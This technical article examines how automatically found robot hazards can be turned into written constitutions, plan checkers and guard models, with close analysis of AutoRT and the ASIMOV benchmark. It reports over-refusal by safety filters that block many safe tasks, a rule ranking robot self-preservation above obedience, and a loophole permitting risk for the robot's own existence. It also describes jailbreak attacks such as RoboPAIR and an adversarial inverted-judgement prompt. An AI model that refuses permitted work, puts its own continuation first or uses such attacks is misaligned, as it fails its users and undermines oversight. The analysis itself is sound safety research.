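# Turning automatically found robot hazards into constitutions, plan checkers and guard models

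## What is a found robot hazard, and where can it be fed back?

A language-directed robot takes instructions in ordinary speech or text and works out the movements needed to follow them. It uses large neural networks like those behind chatbots, so it can handle objects and requests that nobody programmed in advance. This flexibility can also lead to accidents that collision sensors cannot detect. For example, a robot can slowly and gently put a soft toy on a hot stove without hitting anything.

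Automated tools now produce thousands of such cases. Deciding what to do with them is a separate engineering problem. Developers can patch the system by writing a rule, programming a check, storing a lesson or retraining a model. It is hard to tell whether a patch prompted by the soft toy also covers a tea towel, an aerosol can, or a danger that no search has found yet.

### How the robot decides what to do

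Most current systems split the work between two models. The planner turns the user's request into a sequence of steps. It is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) then takes each step and the camera images and outputs robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then issues an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks that instruction into segments of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and then into motions of the arm and gripper. The VLA's output goes to a low-level controller, conventional software that drives the motors and keeps speed, position and contact force within bounds.

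Google has kept this division in its latest models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that hands movement over to whichever VLA the developer has connected, calling it as a tool just as it calls a web search. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists about a dozen families of such planners, including NVIDIA's and Tencent's. Some robots have no VLA. The robot tested in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) has a language model as its planner, which calls ready-made functions such as "go to this location".

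So the planner normally chooses what to do and the VLA chooses how. If the soft toy ends up on the burner, the most likely cause is a line of text in the plan, which other software can read before anything moves. But there isn't always a plan to read, because a user can instruct a VLA directly and some general models now issue motion commands themselves. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which seven leading models received harmful robot instructions in simulation. The models refused 73% of the instructions when they came as text requests from a user, 25% when the models had to write robot code, and 18–19% when they had to command gripper poses or joint angles directly. Good judgement in conversation evidently does not carry over to motor commands, so a patch that improves a model's answers to safety questions may do much less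 for its movements.

### Semantic hazards

Robot safety engineering developed around physical limits. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), an earlier report by the same Google DeepMind team, groups these under "physical action safety", which covers avoiding obstacles, staying inside the workspace, keeping balance and holding contact forces to a safe level. Engineers build such protections into the lowest layers of control, and industrial standards also cover them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO 10218-1 for physical hazards in general and ISO/TS 15066 for limits on power and force when a robot works beside people. A sensor can measure whether a robot has exceeded a numerical force limit.

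A semantic hazard is a danger that comes from what objects, people and instructions mean in context, not just from the robot's motion. The standard example is a soft toy on a stove. Another is serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, where the arm moves exactly as it would for any other guest.

The same instruction can also be reasonable in one context and alarming in another. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an order to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table, which is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler clearing dinner. The hazard depends just as much on the action. In an example from *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a potted plant stands above a power strip. Watering the plant could cause an electrical accident, while moving the power strip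 away is harmless and even helpful. A list of forbidden objects would get many of these cases wrong, so whoever judges an action needs to see the scene as well.

The benchmark *HazardArena* (2026) separates semantic from physical safety by pairing each unsafe scene with a safe twin that has the same layout and requires the same movements. Only the meaning of the scene differs, so a collision sensor would return identical readings for both. Semantic safeguards don't replace physical ones, though. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover.

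### From an automated search to a record

Automated tools find semantic hazards in several ways. Sermanet and colleagues start with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A VLM proposes an edit that would make the scene precarious, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator makes the edit. The VLM then writes instructions for the new scene, some harmless and some not. The researchers also give a language model American emergency-room reports, and it rewrites each injury as a short scenario with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a more adversarial method, in which an attacker model rewrites the instruction for an ordinary task or alters the image to provoke a mistake, and a third model rates the target model's response.

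A found hazard is a recorded case, produced by an automated search or generator, in which a judge has rated a robot's action unsafe. Rewritten injury reports and successful attacks can both become found hazards, but they provide somewhat different evidence. A rewritten injury report describes an action that would be dangerous if a robot took it, whether or not any robot would, while a successful attack exposes a mistake that a particular model made. The successful attack is therefore more useful for deciding what to patch first.

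A finder might produce the following record for the soft toy. The case is invented, but its fields are based on the kind of information that Sermanet and colleagues and Choi and colleagues store.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scene | Camera image of a kitchen: one burner is glowing, and a soft toy lies on the counter next to the stove |
| Instruction | Clear the counter |
| Proposed action | Put the soft toy on the stove |
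| Verdict | Unsafe |
| Reason | The toy's fabric and stuffing can catch fire on a hot burner |

The record keeps the instruction separate from the proposed action because either can be the source of the danger. Asking a robot to clear a counter is fine, but the planner created a hazard by choosing to put things on the stove. A record of only the instruction and the verdict could lead to a rule against tidying. In other cases the instruction itself is the problem, as when Sermanet and colleagues have a robot chef told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Their example output for that case includes a suggested fix (turn the stove off first) and the number of the written rule that the instruction breaks. Choi and colleagues add a risk category, which would be fire in the counter-clearing example, and a description of how the objects in the scene create the danger.

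The verdict is the field that needs the most care. The collection that Sermanet and colleagues released contains about 2.9 million instructions and 1,140 human labels, all in the part reserved for evaluation. For the rest, the model that generated each case also judged what was undesirable, so a patch built on this collection inherits that model's mistakes about danger. For a later, much smaller test set, Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each injury scenario and discarded those on which the raters disagreed too much, which left 319.

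### The loop

Going from a record to a safer robot takes six steps.

1. Find: an automated tool searches for situations in which a robot's action would be dangerous.
2. Judge: a person or a model decides whether the action really is unsafe in that scene.
3. Record: the tool stores the scene, instruction, action, verdict and reason.
4. Generalise: someone, or some model, works out which wider group of cases the record belongs to.
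5. Install: developers put the resulting patch into the robot's software.
6. Retest: they run the original case again, along with related cases that played no part in making the patch and safe cases that resemble it.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. The soft-toy record could become "never put soft toys on a stove", which doesn't cover the tea towel, or "never put anything on a stove", which prevents the robot from cooking. The developer wants a rule that covers the hazard class, a group of hazards with the same cause, in this case flammable things near heat. A developer can't tell from one record where that class ends, and experiments are needed to test whether patches generalize to unseen members of a class.

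Safe near-misses help to mark the boundary between safe and hazardous cases. Choi and colleagues generate them by starting from a dangerous scene and either changing the action so that it avoids the hazard, or removing the hazard and keeping the action. In the toy example, the first method would give a case in which the burner glows but the robot puts the toy on a shelf. The second would give a case in which the robot still puts the toy on the stove, but every burner is off and cold.

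### Four places for a patch

Putting rules into a model's prompt goes back to Constitutional AI, a training method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and the revised answers become training data. Robotics researchers instead include such a list in the model's prompt while the robot is working. They first wrote the rules by hand, as in Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, and later generated them from data.

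Such a list is a robot constitution, and it is the easiest of the four places to change. The developer adds or edits a sentence, such as one about keeping flammable objects away from hot surfaces. Anyone with access to the file can read the change, dispute it or remove it. Using a constitution only means placing its text before each request, so a new rule takes effect with the next one. But the rule works only to the extent that the model interprets it sensibly, and Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review a generated constitution before anyone relies on it.

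A plan checker is separate from the planner and tests each proposed plan against rules before the robot carries it out. In RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, a designer writes the rules in plain language before deployment. While the robot runs, a language model uses its current map to translate the rules into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never enter region A". This model never receives the user's messages. An algorithm then tests the plan against the formulas. A patch to a checker changes a rule or the formula behind it, and applies from the first plan after the designer reloads the rules. Everyone can read the rule, but fewer people can read the formula, which specifies exactly what is forbidden. When a plan fails the check, RoboGuard falls back on one that satisfies the safety formulas, while Safety Chip, an earlier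 checker summarised in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), blocks the action and prompts the planner to try again.

Safety memory is a store of lessons from past cases that a guard looks up while the robot runs. Here the patch is a new entry, perhaps a short note that fabric on a lit burner can ignite, filed with a description of the kitchen where the case arose. Engineers can read the entry if the system keeps it as text. It can take effect once saved, without retraining, but it helps in a new kitchen only if the lookup matches that kitchen to the stored description.

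The slowest route is to change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, because the fix reaches the robot only after a training run, tests and a software update. Developers can retrain the planner itself or a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a proposed action is safe in the current scene. Choi and colleagues trained their guard on 15,100 pairs of images and actions, starting from VLMs with two and four billion parameters. Anyone with the dataset can inspect the examples, and the guard explains each warning in writing, but nobody can find the rule about burners by reading the weights. Retraining the planner also risks damaging its ordinary skills, which depend on the same weights. One reason Choi and colleagues give for using a separate guard is that planners also responsible for safety tend either to miss dangers or to see them everywhere.

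A developer can feed one hazard back into several of these places. They could add a written rule the same afternoon as a temporary safeguard while they collect training examples for the next release.

### Counting what a patch does

A safeguard can fail by allowing unsafe actions or by blocking safe ones, so evaluating it takes two numbers. Recall is the share of unsafe actions it stops, and the false-block rate is the share of safe actions it stops.

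Suppose a planner proposes 100 actions, of which 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. A guard stops 16 of the unsafe actions and 8 of the safe ones. Its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its false-block rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Both rates are needed to judge a guard, because it could reach 100% recall by blocking every action or a 0% false-block rate by blocking none.

Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. The guard above gets 88 of 100 right, but a guard that blocked nothing would still score 80%, because 80 of the 100 actions were safe. The "alignment rate" of Sermanet and colleagues is an accuracy figure, so it does not separate missed dangers from needless refusals. A guard can also have high recall but miss the most severe hazards, for example by catching every scratched table and missing the fires, so Jindal and colleagues also measure recall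 on high-severity cases alone.

The proportion of unsafe actions also matters, and test sets overstate it. Slightly more than half of the pairs in Choi and colleagues' training data are risky, but a household robot would hopefully propose something dangerous far less often. If the same guard checks 2,000 actions of which only 10 are unsafe, it stops 8 of those 10 and 199 of the 1,990 safe ones. The owner sees about 25 false alarms for every real one, and may well switch the guard off.

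## How well do written rules filter the tasks a robot sets itself?

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, sent a fleet of robots around office buildings to find tasks and attempt them, in order to collect training data. People can produce such data by steering robot arms remotely, but this is slow, so the researchers let the robots propose their own tasks and wrote a constitution to keep the proposals sensible. They also published counts of what the rules caught and missed, which makes AutoRT a useful baseline for later work.

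*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes seven months of operation in four buildings with 53 robots, over 20 of them running at once at the peak. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) gives the total as 52 robots. Each robot had one arm, a wheeled base and a camera on its head. Together they made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, which the researchers call episodes.

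### From camera image to task

A robot drove to a spot where its map showed objects. A VLM described the camera image in text and named five objects in it. A language model then read the description and the constitution and proposed three or ten tasks, depending on how the robot would carry them out.

A language model then filtered the proposed tasks in a second pass. Its prompt repeated the constitution and described three ways of carrying out a task: a person could steer the arm remotely (teleoperation), a hand-coded routine could pick something up, or the robot could use RT-2, an early VLA. For each proposal, the model either chose one of these methods or rejected the task and gave a reason. AutoRT picked one accepted task at random, the robot attempted it, and software scored how much the recording differed from earlier ones before the cycle started again. The researchers did not train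 the language model for any of this.

The language model received a text description of the scene instead of the camera image. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this description is a bottleneck, and that the VLM sometimes reported objects that weren't there. The filter didn't receive even the description. Its prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, contains only the rules, the available methods, 14 worked examples and the proposed tasks. That is enough to reject "pick up the knife", because the task names a dangerous object. But if the proposed task is to put a toy on the stove, the filter has no way to determine whether the burner is lit unless the proposal mentions it.

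### The constitution

AutoRT's constitution had nine rules in four categories, paraphrased here.

| Category | Rules |
|---|---|
| Foundational | F1: do not injure a human. F2: protect your own existence, unless that conflicts with F1. F3: obey humans, unless that conflicts with F1 or F2. |
| Safety | S1: attempt nothing that involves humans, animals or other living things. S2: do not handle sharp objects. S3: do not handle electrical objects. |
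| Embodiment | E1: lift nothing heavier than a book. E2: attempt nothing that needs two arms. |
| Guidance | G1: follow the human command, if there is one. |

The foundational rules adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Asimov's laws, as Sermanet and colleagues summarise them, also forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and they rank obedience above self-preservation. Ahn and colleagues dropped the inaction clause because their robots could do so little. They ranked self-preservation above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robots, by asking for unsafe tasks, than the robots were to endanger people.

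The safety rules ban whole kinds of objects, which is reasonable for a robot that only needs something to practise on and can pick up a sponge instead. A household robot under the same rules could not chop vegetables or feed the cat. Even these broad bans leave room for interpretation. One worked example in the filter prompt allows pouring a kettle into a plant, although S1 seems to forbid this because a plant is a living thing.

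The soft toy from the previous section would have been a difficult case. Two of the worked examples accept picking up a toy or a teddy bear, and no rule mentions heat or flammable materials. The filter might have rejected an electric stove as an electrical object under S3, but for a gas stove it would have had to infer that a fire could injure someone.

The guidance rule let an operator steer the proposals, and it provides a simple way to check that text in the prompt changes what the model suggests. The researchers placed a robot in front of five scenes with commands such as "collect gardening tasks" and generated 75 tasks. With the command in the prompt, 61% of the tasks were relevant to it, compared with 28% without. The share of tasks the robot could physically do was slightly lower with the command, at 77% compared with 83%.

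### The test in ordinary scenes

Ahn and colleagues tested the filter by labelling all 259 tasks that AutoRT generated for 64 scenes. They judged 228 (88%) acceptable and 31 unsuitable. The filter let through 214 of the 259 tasks, and 200 of those (93%) were acceptable.

The increase from 88% to 93% is a poor measure of the filter, because most of the tasks were acceptable to begin with. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a recall of 55%. The paper's counts imply, though it does not state, that the filter also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, a false-block rate of about 12%. Most of its 45 rejections were therefore mistakes. Ahn and colleagues consider rejecting too much better than rejecting too little. They are probably right for data collection, where losing a proposed task does little harm, but a mistaken rejection would matter more to an owner waiting for the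 robot to do the task.

The other 14 unsuitable tasks, nearly half of the total, got past the constitution, and the teleoperators rejected them. All 14 came from the prompt for teleoperated tasks, which asked for complex and creative motions and discouraged boring ones. The researchers blame this push for variety. It was sensible to encourage riskier suggestions here, because a person would read each task before taking control of the arm.

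The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still cites the 17 out of 31 as a reason AutoRT needed human oversight. It describes all 31 tasks as unsafe, which is a little too strong, because Ahn and colleagues also counted tasks as unsuitable if the robot couldn't do them. Peeling a banana with one arm would count, for example. The filter's recall on dangerous tasks alone could therefore be higher or lower than 55%.

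The seven months of operation also don't show how much the written rules contributed to safety, because the robots had so many other protections. Google DeepMind's announcement describes the fleet as safely run, but about 95% of the episodes (73,293) used the hand-coded picking routine, which can do little besides lift an object. Only 3,060 were teleoperated and 936 used RT-2. Staff removed objects unsafe for a robot to handle, and the arms stopped if the force on a joint passed a threshold. Unless the workspace was barricaded, a supervisor, usually responsible for three to five robots, kept them all in sight and could disable any of them with a physical switch.

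### The test in hazardous scenes

The researchers set up five scenes containing things a robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They generated tasks with three different prompts. The "unsafe" prompt told the model that it was a robot disassembling an office and gave examples such as twisting someone's hand. The "minimal" prompt described the job without any rules, and the "constitutional" prompt included the rules. They then ran each set of proposed tasks through two filters, one with the rules and one without.

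The counts below come from the paper's results, except the number of unsafe tasks, which was calculated by subtraction. "Safe" again means both safe and feasible.

| Prompt that proposed the tasks | Before filtering | After the filter without rules | After the filter with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 13 safe, 36 unsafe | 11 safe, 32 unsafe | 13 safe, 2 unsafe |
| Minimal | 9 safe, 41 unsafe | 5 safe, 29 unsafe | 8 safe, 6 unsafe |
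| Constitutional | 35 safe, 15 unsafe | 26 safe, 13 unsafe | 25 safe, 5 unsafe |

With the minimal prompt, only 18% of the proposals were safe (9 of 50). Adding the constitution raised this to 70% (35 of 50), and the constitutional filter raised it to 83% (25 of 30). Most of the improvement came from showing the model the rules before it proposed tasks. On their project page, Ahn and colleagues report only the overall rise from 18% to 83%, without showing how much each stage contributed.

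It also hides the cost. The constitutional filter cut the number of unsafe tasks from 15 to 5, but the number of safe tasks fell from 35 to 25. It threw away one good task for every bad one it caught, a false-block rate of 29%. The rules themselves may not be to blame for this. The filter without rules threw away 9 safe tasks and caught only 2 unsafe ones, so much of the loss seems to come from asking a language model to judge the list at all. (That filter wasn't completely free of rules either. Its worked examples still include rejections that cite E1, E2 and F1.)

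The paper reports recall for the constitutional prompt and constitutional filter as 26/39, or 67%. The fraction is evidently a misprint, because there were only 15 unsafe proposals to catch. The counts give 10/15, which is also 67%. The fraction 26/39 appears in the row above as the share of safe tasks after the filter without rules, so someone probably copied it into the wrong cell. With only 15 cases, the result is compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 40% and 85%.

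The same filter had a recall of 94% on proposals from the unsafe prompt and 85% on those from the minimal prompt. Its recall probably dropped to 67% because the constitution had already removed the obvious cases. A language model had proposed the remaining tasks despite reading the rules, and the filter was a language model reading the same rules. If the filter had kept its 85% recall, about 2 of the 15 unsafe tasks would have got through instead of 5. So a developer shouldn't treat two such checks as independent when estimating their combined success rate.

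In a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, the filter with rules rejected every use of the scissors under S2. It also rejected most tasks involving the extinguisher, but under E1, because the extinguisher was too heavy. It allowed the robot to rotate the extinguisher and read the label. No rule requires the robot to leave emergency equipment where people can find it, so the rules would not have stopped it from moving a fire blanket, which is light and neither sharp nor electrical.

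The hazardous-scene test used scenes with people, imitation animals and sharp objects, which rules S1 and S2 already name. It therefore shows that a written rule helps considerably against the hazards it describes, but it provides hardly any information about hazards the rule-writers hadn't thought of.

### Newer models, and the missing feedback

Google has since replaced the models AutoRT relied on. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, alongside the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner processes the scene directly, which removes the text bottleneck. Google also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA and asks for human help when it is uncertain. AutoRT's filter similarly rejected tasks or sent them to a teleoperator. *Gemini Robotics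 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the VLA's successor on 10 November.

With the new VLA, Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Google DeepMind says that Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks in a new test of hundreds of disguised unsafe orders, compared with 82% for ER 2. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. They also measure something different from AutoRT's recall, because the unsafe ideas come from a user rather than the robot's own planner. A resistance rate also doesn't show how many harmless orders the model refuses.

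*PlayWorld* (2026) also lets a robot set its own tasks. A VLM proposes instructions from the camera image and a VLA carries them out, and the system can run autonomously for up to eight hours without a break. No teleoperator reads each proposal before the arm moves, so a recall like AutoRT's 55% would be much harder to accept.

Better models could well raise that figure, but AutoRT also had no way to learn from its misses. The researchers wrote every rule by hand, and after each attempt the system scored only how varied the data was. When a teleoperator turned down a task, AutoRT had in effect found an unsuitable proposal and obtained a human verdict on it, which are the first two steps of the loop described earlier. Nobody then worked out what the 14 rejected tasks had in common, or added a rule or a worked example to the prompt and ran the test again. Ahn and colleagues note that such rejections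 could serve as data for improving task generation, and their project page lists safer tasks among the next steps. Pierre Sermanet, who had worked on AutoRT's task generation and filtering, later pursued a related idea in the ASIMOV benchmark, for which the team generated rules automatically from data.

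## How is a found hazard turned into a written rule, and do such rules help?

AutoRT's designers wrote nine rules by hand. A household robot will meet many more kinds of danger than nine, and nobody can think of them all in advance. Sermanet and colleagues therefore used generative models to invent many dangerous scenes and write rules for each one. They also built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions that measures how well a model's judgments of instructions match people's.

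At the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, Sermanet and colleagues reported that a model scored 58.6% without rules and as high as 84.3% with generated ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from a test in which the model was told to treat good as bad. When the model worked normally, the rules added about four points.

### From a photograph to a rule

The process starts with video of everyday tasks, filmed from the point of view of one-armed mobile robots and of people wearing head-mounted cameras. A VLM (Gemini 1.5 Pro) proposes a dangerous edit to an ordinary frame, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator (Imagen 3) makes the edit.

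Gemini then invents several jobs the robot might have in the edited scene. For each job, it writes some instructions that it classes as neutral, some as desirable and some as undesirable. In the same response, it writes rules that would prevent the undesirable behaviour and favour the desirable behaviour.

The chainsaw scene produced four rules. The most specific is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The other three would be sensible advice in almost any scene. They call for putting safety first around dangerous objects, keeping the workspace organised and following established safety protocols.

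The training part of the image collection has 11,080 scenes and 288,421 instructions, about 26 per scene. All of the image-derived constitutions come from this part. No rules came from the injury reports described earlier, although the image-derived rules also improved some scores on questions about injuries.

The rules depend on what the VLM labels as dangerous, and its labels can be odd. For a picture of a pot on a lit stove, Gemini labelled turning up the heat to boil the pot faster as undesirable for a café robot, but turning on the empty burner next to it as neutral. Most cooks would probably worry more about the empty burner being lit.

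A rule can also turn a detail of one scene into a general restriction. One generated rule is "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", which would prevent a robot from moving around most buildings alone. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a healthcare facility might want this rule, and they recommend that people edit the constitution for each site.

The VLM wrote the bad instruction, judged it and wrote a rule against it before any planner was given the scene, so the rule may address a mistake that planners never make. The rule also cannot address a danger that the VLM fails to recognise.

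### From thousands of rules to a constitution

The simplest way to assemble a constitution is to pick rules at random until there are enough. Alternatively, a language model can summarise the rules by identifying the main themes, writing a small constitution for each, and joining the results. In one case this turned 765 rules into 306 lines under headings such as electrical safety and fire safety. The summary kept some practical details, such as not swinging the arm quickly near people.

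The third method, Auto-Merge, builds a constitution one rule at a time. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) introduced it for rules that a model derived from its memory of 824 works of science fiction and popular science.

1. Start with a random sample of rules.
2. Take another rule and ask a language model whether it has ethical problems. If so, discard it.
3. Compare the new rule with each rule already in the constitution. If two overlap, keep the one that the model considers more important.
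4. If the new rule overlaps with nothing, add it.
5. When the constitution is complete, rank its rules by importance.

While building one constitution of 128 rules, Auto-Merge rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted about 6%. The ethical check examines each candidate by itself, and the comparison between rules looks for overlap. The published outline has no step for checking whether two rules contradict each other, although it simplifies the actual prompts. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that comparing rules in pairs is a limitation and that a later method should consider the whole constitution.

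Keeping the more important of two overlapping rules also favours general rules. A rule about soft toys and burners overlaps with a rule about fire hazards, and a model would probably rank the fire rule higher. The 32-rule constitution that Auto-Merge built from the images seems to show this effect. It does not mention knives, stoves or chainsaws, and one of its most specific rules is about keeping non-compostable items out of compost bins. Four of the rules tell the robot to follow protocols, but the constitution does not include any.

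For the soft toy in the earlier example, the closest rules in this constitution are to report fire hazards, to follow fire-safety protocols and to know where the extinguishers are. To apply any of them, the model must already know that a toy on a lit burner is a fire hazard. The constitution doesn't supply that fact, and a model that already knows it hardly needs the rules.

### The amendment loop

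Even a sensible rule gives the wrong answer in some situations. Auto-amending searches for such situations and rewrites the rule to deal with them.

1. A language model receives a rule and invents a situation that breaks it, meaning one in which following the rule leads to a bad result.
2. The model writes an amendment that allows the rule to handle this situation.
3. The loop repeats with the amended rule until the model finds no more breaking cases.

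Sermanet and colleagues illustrate the idea with surgery and Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Suppose a patient will die without an operation that only a robot can perform. The law forbids the robot to operate, because cutting the patient open is an injury, but it also forbids the robot to refuse, because the patient would then die through its inaction. A robot that puts the ban on injury first will let the patient die. The amendment adds a duty to minimise harm, which allows the robot to operate because a surgical wound is less harmful than death.

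In the next round, a model would look for a case that breaks the new wording. It might imagine a robot that takes organs from one healthy person to save five patients, and then add a clause about consent. This round is hypothetical, but Sermanet and colleagues warn that a goal of maximising overall good can harm individuals. The amendment also makes the law harder to apply, because a robot must predict and compare the results of several actions to minimise harm, whereas it only needs to recognise an injury to obey a ban on injury.

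One published example starts with a rule that tells the robot to do what it thinks it should do. Ten rounds of amendment lengthened it from 63 characters to 535. The final version covers long-term consequences, conflicting duties and harm to non-human life, and accepts that some harm may be unavoidable. Its average score on the benchmark rose from 53.0% to 70.9%. Sermanet and colleagues found that after about ten rounds, rules usually become wordy and general and start to resemble each other, which brings back some of the overlap that Auto-Merge removed.

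An amendment can close a loophole. In their science-fiction paper, Sermanet and colleagues begin with a rule that allows violence against humans in immediate self-defence. By its fifth amendment, the rule forbids self-defence that poses any risk of harm to a human. But amended constitutions can contain loopholes too. Under one twice-amended constitution, the robot must prioritise safety unless "a greater good for humanity or for my own existence" justifies more risk, which could let it endanger people to preserve itself.

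In all these examples, a language model generated the case that broke the rule, and nobody observed it on a robot. This makes the search easy and safe, because nobody has to be harmed to expose a flaw like the one in the First Law, but it limits the search to failures the model can generate. The loop also doesn't recheck earlier cases against the latest wording. To fit the six-step process described at the start, auto-amending would need a real hazard finder as its first step and a retest as its last.

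### The questions in the ASIMOV Benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on a five-part validation set, with different scenes and instructions from those used to generate the rules.

| Part | Instructions or answers to judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 1,311 | 789 |
| Images collected by hand | 159 | 0 |
| Injury reports | 319 | 163 |
| Dilemmas from auto-amending | 200 | 35 |
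| Dilemmas from science fiction | 284 | 153 |
| Total | 2,273 | 1,140 |

The generated images, which account for 69% of the human labels, come from the process described above, so they resemble the scenes behind the image-derived rules. Sermanet and colleagues admit that the wording of these instructions often reveals the answer. For instance, it is clear without a picture that a robot shouldn't leave a kitchen with the stove on.

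They collected the second set of images by hand to fix this. Its questions include whether a person should place a finger or a sheet of paper under the object in view, which can only be answered by looking at the picture. But the paper lists no human labels for this set, even though it best tests whether a model uses the image.

The injury questions draw on 338,265 American emergency-room cases from 2023. Gemini retold them from the viewpoint of the injured person or someone nearby, such as a caretaker who has just mopped a school hallway and whose possible actions include putting up warning signs or leaving without doing so. Because some kinds of injury are more common than others, the researchers re-weighted the data to make the situations more diverse. To make some questions harder, they had a model add a fact that should reverse the right answer.

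The dilemmas include the breaking cases that auto-amending generates. Others come from science fiction, such as what an AI should do when its owner wants as many paper clips as possible. These questions test ethical reasoning, but they have little to do with household hazards, such as those involving soft toys and stoves.

For each question, the model decides whether an instruction is acceptable, and its alignment rate is the share of its verdicts that match those of human voters. The voters judged desirability, which includes preferences as well as danger. No robot acts during the test, so a high score shows that the model judges written instructions well, but it doesn't show that the robot would act safely.

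### What the 84.3% consists of

Sermanet and colleagues ran each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model answers the question. In adversary mode, the prompt tells the model that its sense of good and bad is inverted and that it should classify good as bad, but also that it should adhere strictly to its constitution if it has one. This mode imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted and tests how much protection the written rules provide on their own. The main figure reported is the average of the two modes.

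The table compares the best constitution with some much shorter ones. All results use Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| "There are no rules to follow" | 30 | 64.8% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| Do what most humans would do, and nothing they would not | 77 | 85.0% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
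| Do what a good person would do, and nothing they would not, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 merged rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution raises the average by 25.7 points compared with no constitution. The gain is 47.3 points in adversary mode but only 4.1 in normal mode, so adversary mode accounts for 92% of the improvement.

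The score of 33.6% without a constitution is also a poor baseline, because the prompt told the model to reverse its judgement. A model that did so perfectly would have scored about 16%, so a low score mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. With a constitution, the model had a second instruction that conflicted with the first, and a fixed text to compare each case with.

Sermanet and colleagues also asked the two groups different questions. They asked the model without a constitution whether an instruction was desirable, and the model with one whether the instruction violated the constitution. They acknowledge that the desirability question is more ambiguous, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage in both modes.

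A very short constitution makes a better baseline because the model is asked the same question as with the long ones. "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode, while the best constitution, at nearly 300,000 characters, scored 87.7%. So a three-word rule that required no found hazards produced most of the gain. The long constitution also makes each check slower and more expensive.

Even the remaining 1.4 points may not be real. With 1,140 labels, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about two points either way, and more if answers about the same picture tend to be right or wrong together. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions on the same validation questions, and the best score among so many tends to overstate how well that constitution would do on new questions.

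One likely reason for the small gain in normal mode is that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote, amended and applied the rules, so the constitution could remind the model of what it knew but add little to it. Sermanet and colleagues raise a similar objection, asking why robots need a constitution if models already have common sense. They reply that a shared text makes different models behave consistently, helps small models that know less, and lets people read and change the rules. These are good reasons to write rules down even if accuracy stays the same, but the benchmark doesn't test them.

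On the injury questions, a constitution of six image-derived rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 94.7% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%. Asimov's Three Laws lowered Gemini's score to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's to 92.0%. A developer who switches models can't assume that an old constitution will have the same effect. These differences are small, though, as there were only 163 human labels and five points is about eight answers.

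### Do the rules stop a successful attack?

The large gain in adversary mode probably does not predict how a robot would cope with a real attack, because the adversary prompt included an order to obey the constitution, which a real attacker would leave out. Sermanet and colleagues propose to protect the rules by putting them in a separate "safety brain", which would check commands from the main model before they reach the motors. They did not build it, but they tested the checking step on RoboPAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until a robot's model agrees to something dangerous.

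One test used seven self-driving cases in which the attack had already succeeded, including collisions with a bus and a pedestrian. A second copy of Gemini judged the resulting commands. Without a constitution, it caught five of the seven. When prompted to generate examples before answering and reminded that the situation was real, it caught all seven, still without a constitution. With the same prompting and an expanded, four-law version of Asimov's laws, it caught five. After five rounds of amendments to those laws, it caught all seven.

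Much of the protection evidently comes from using a second model that never took part in the attacker's conversation. The constitutions may add some, but seven cases are too few to tell how much. Every command in the test was bad, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. More rounds of amendment didn't reliably improve the results. With a 12-rule constitution, the checker caught all seven after one round but only five after ten.

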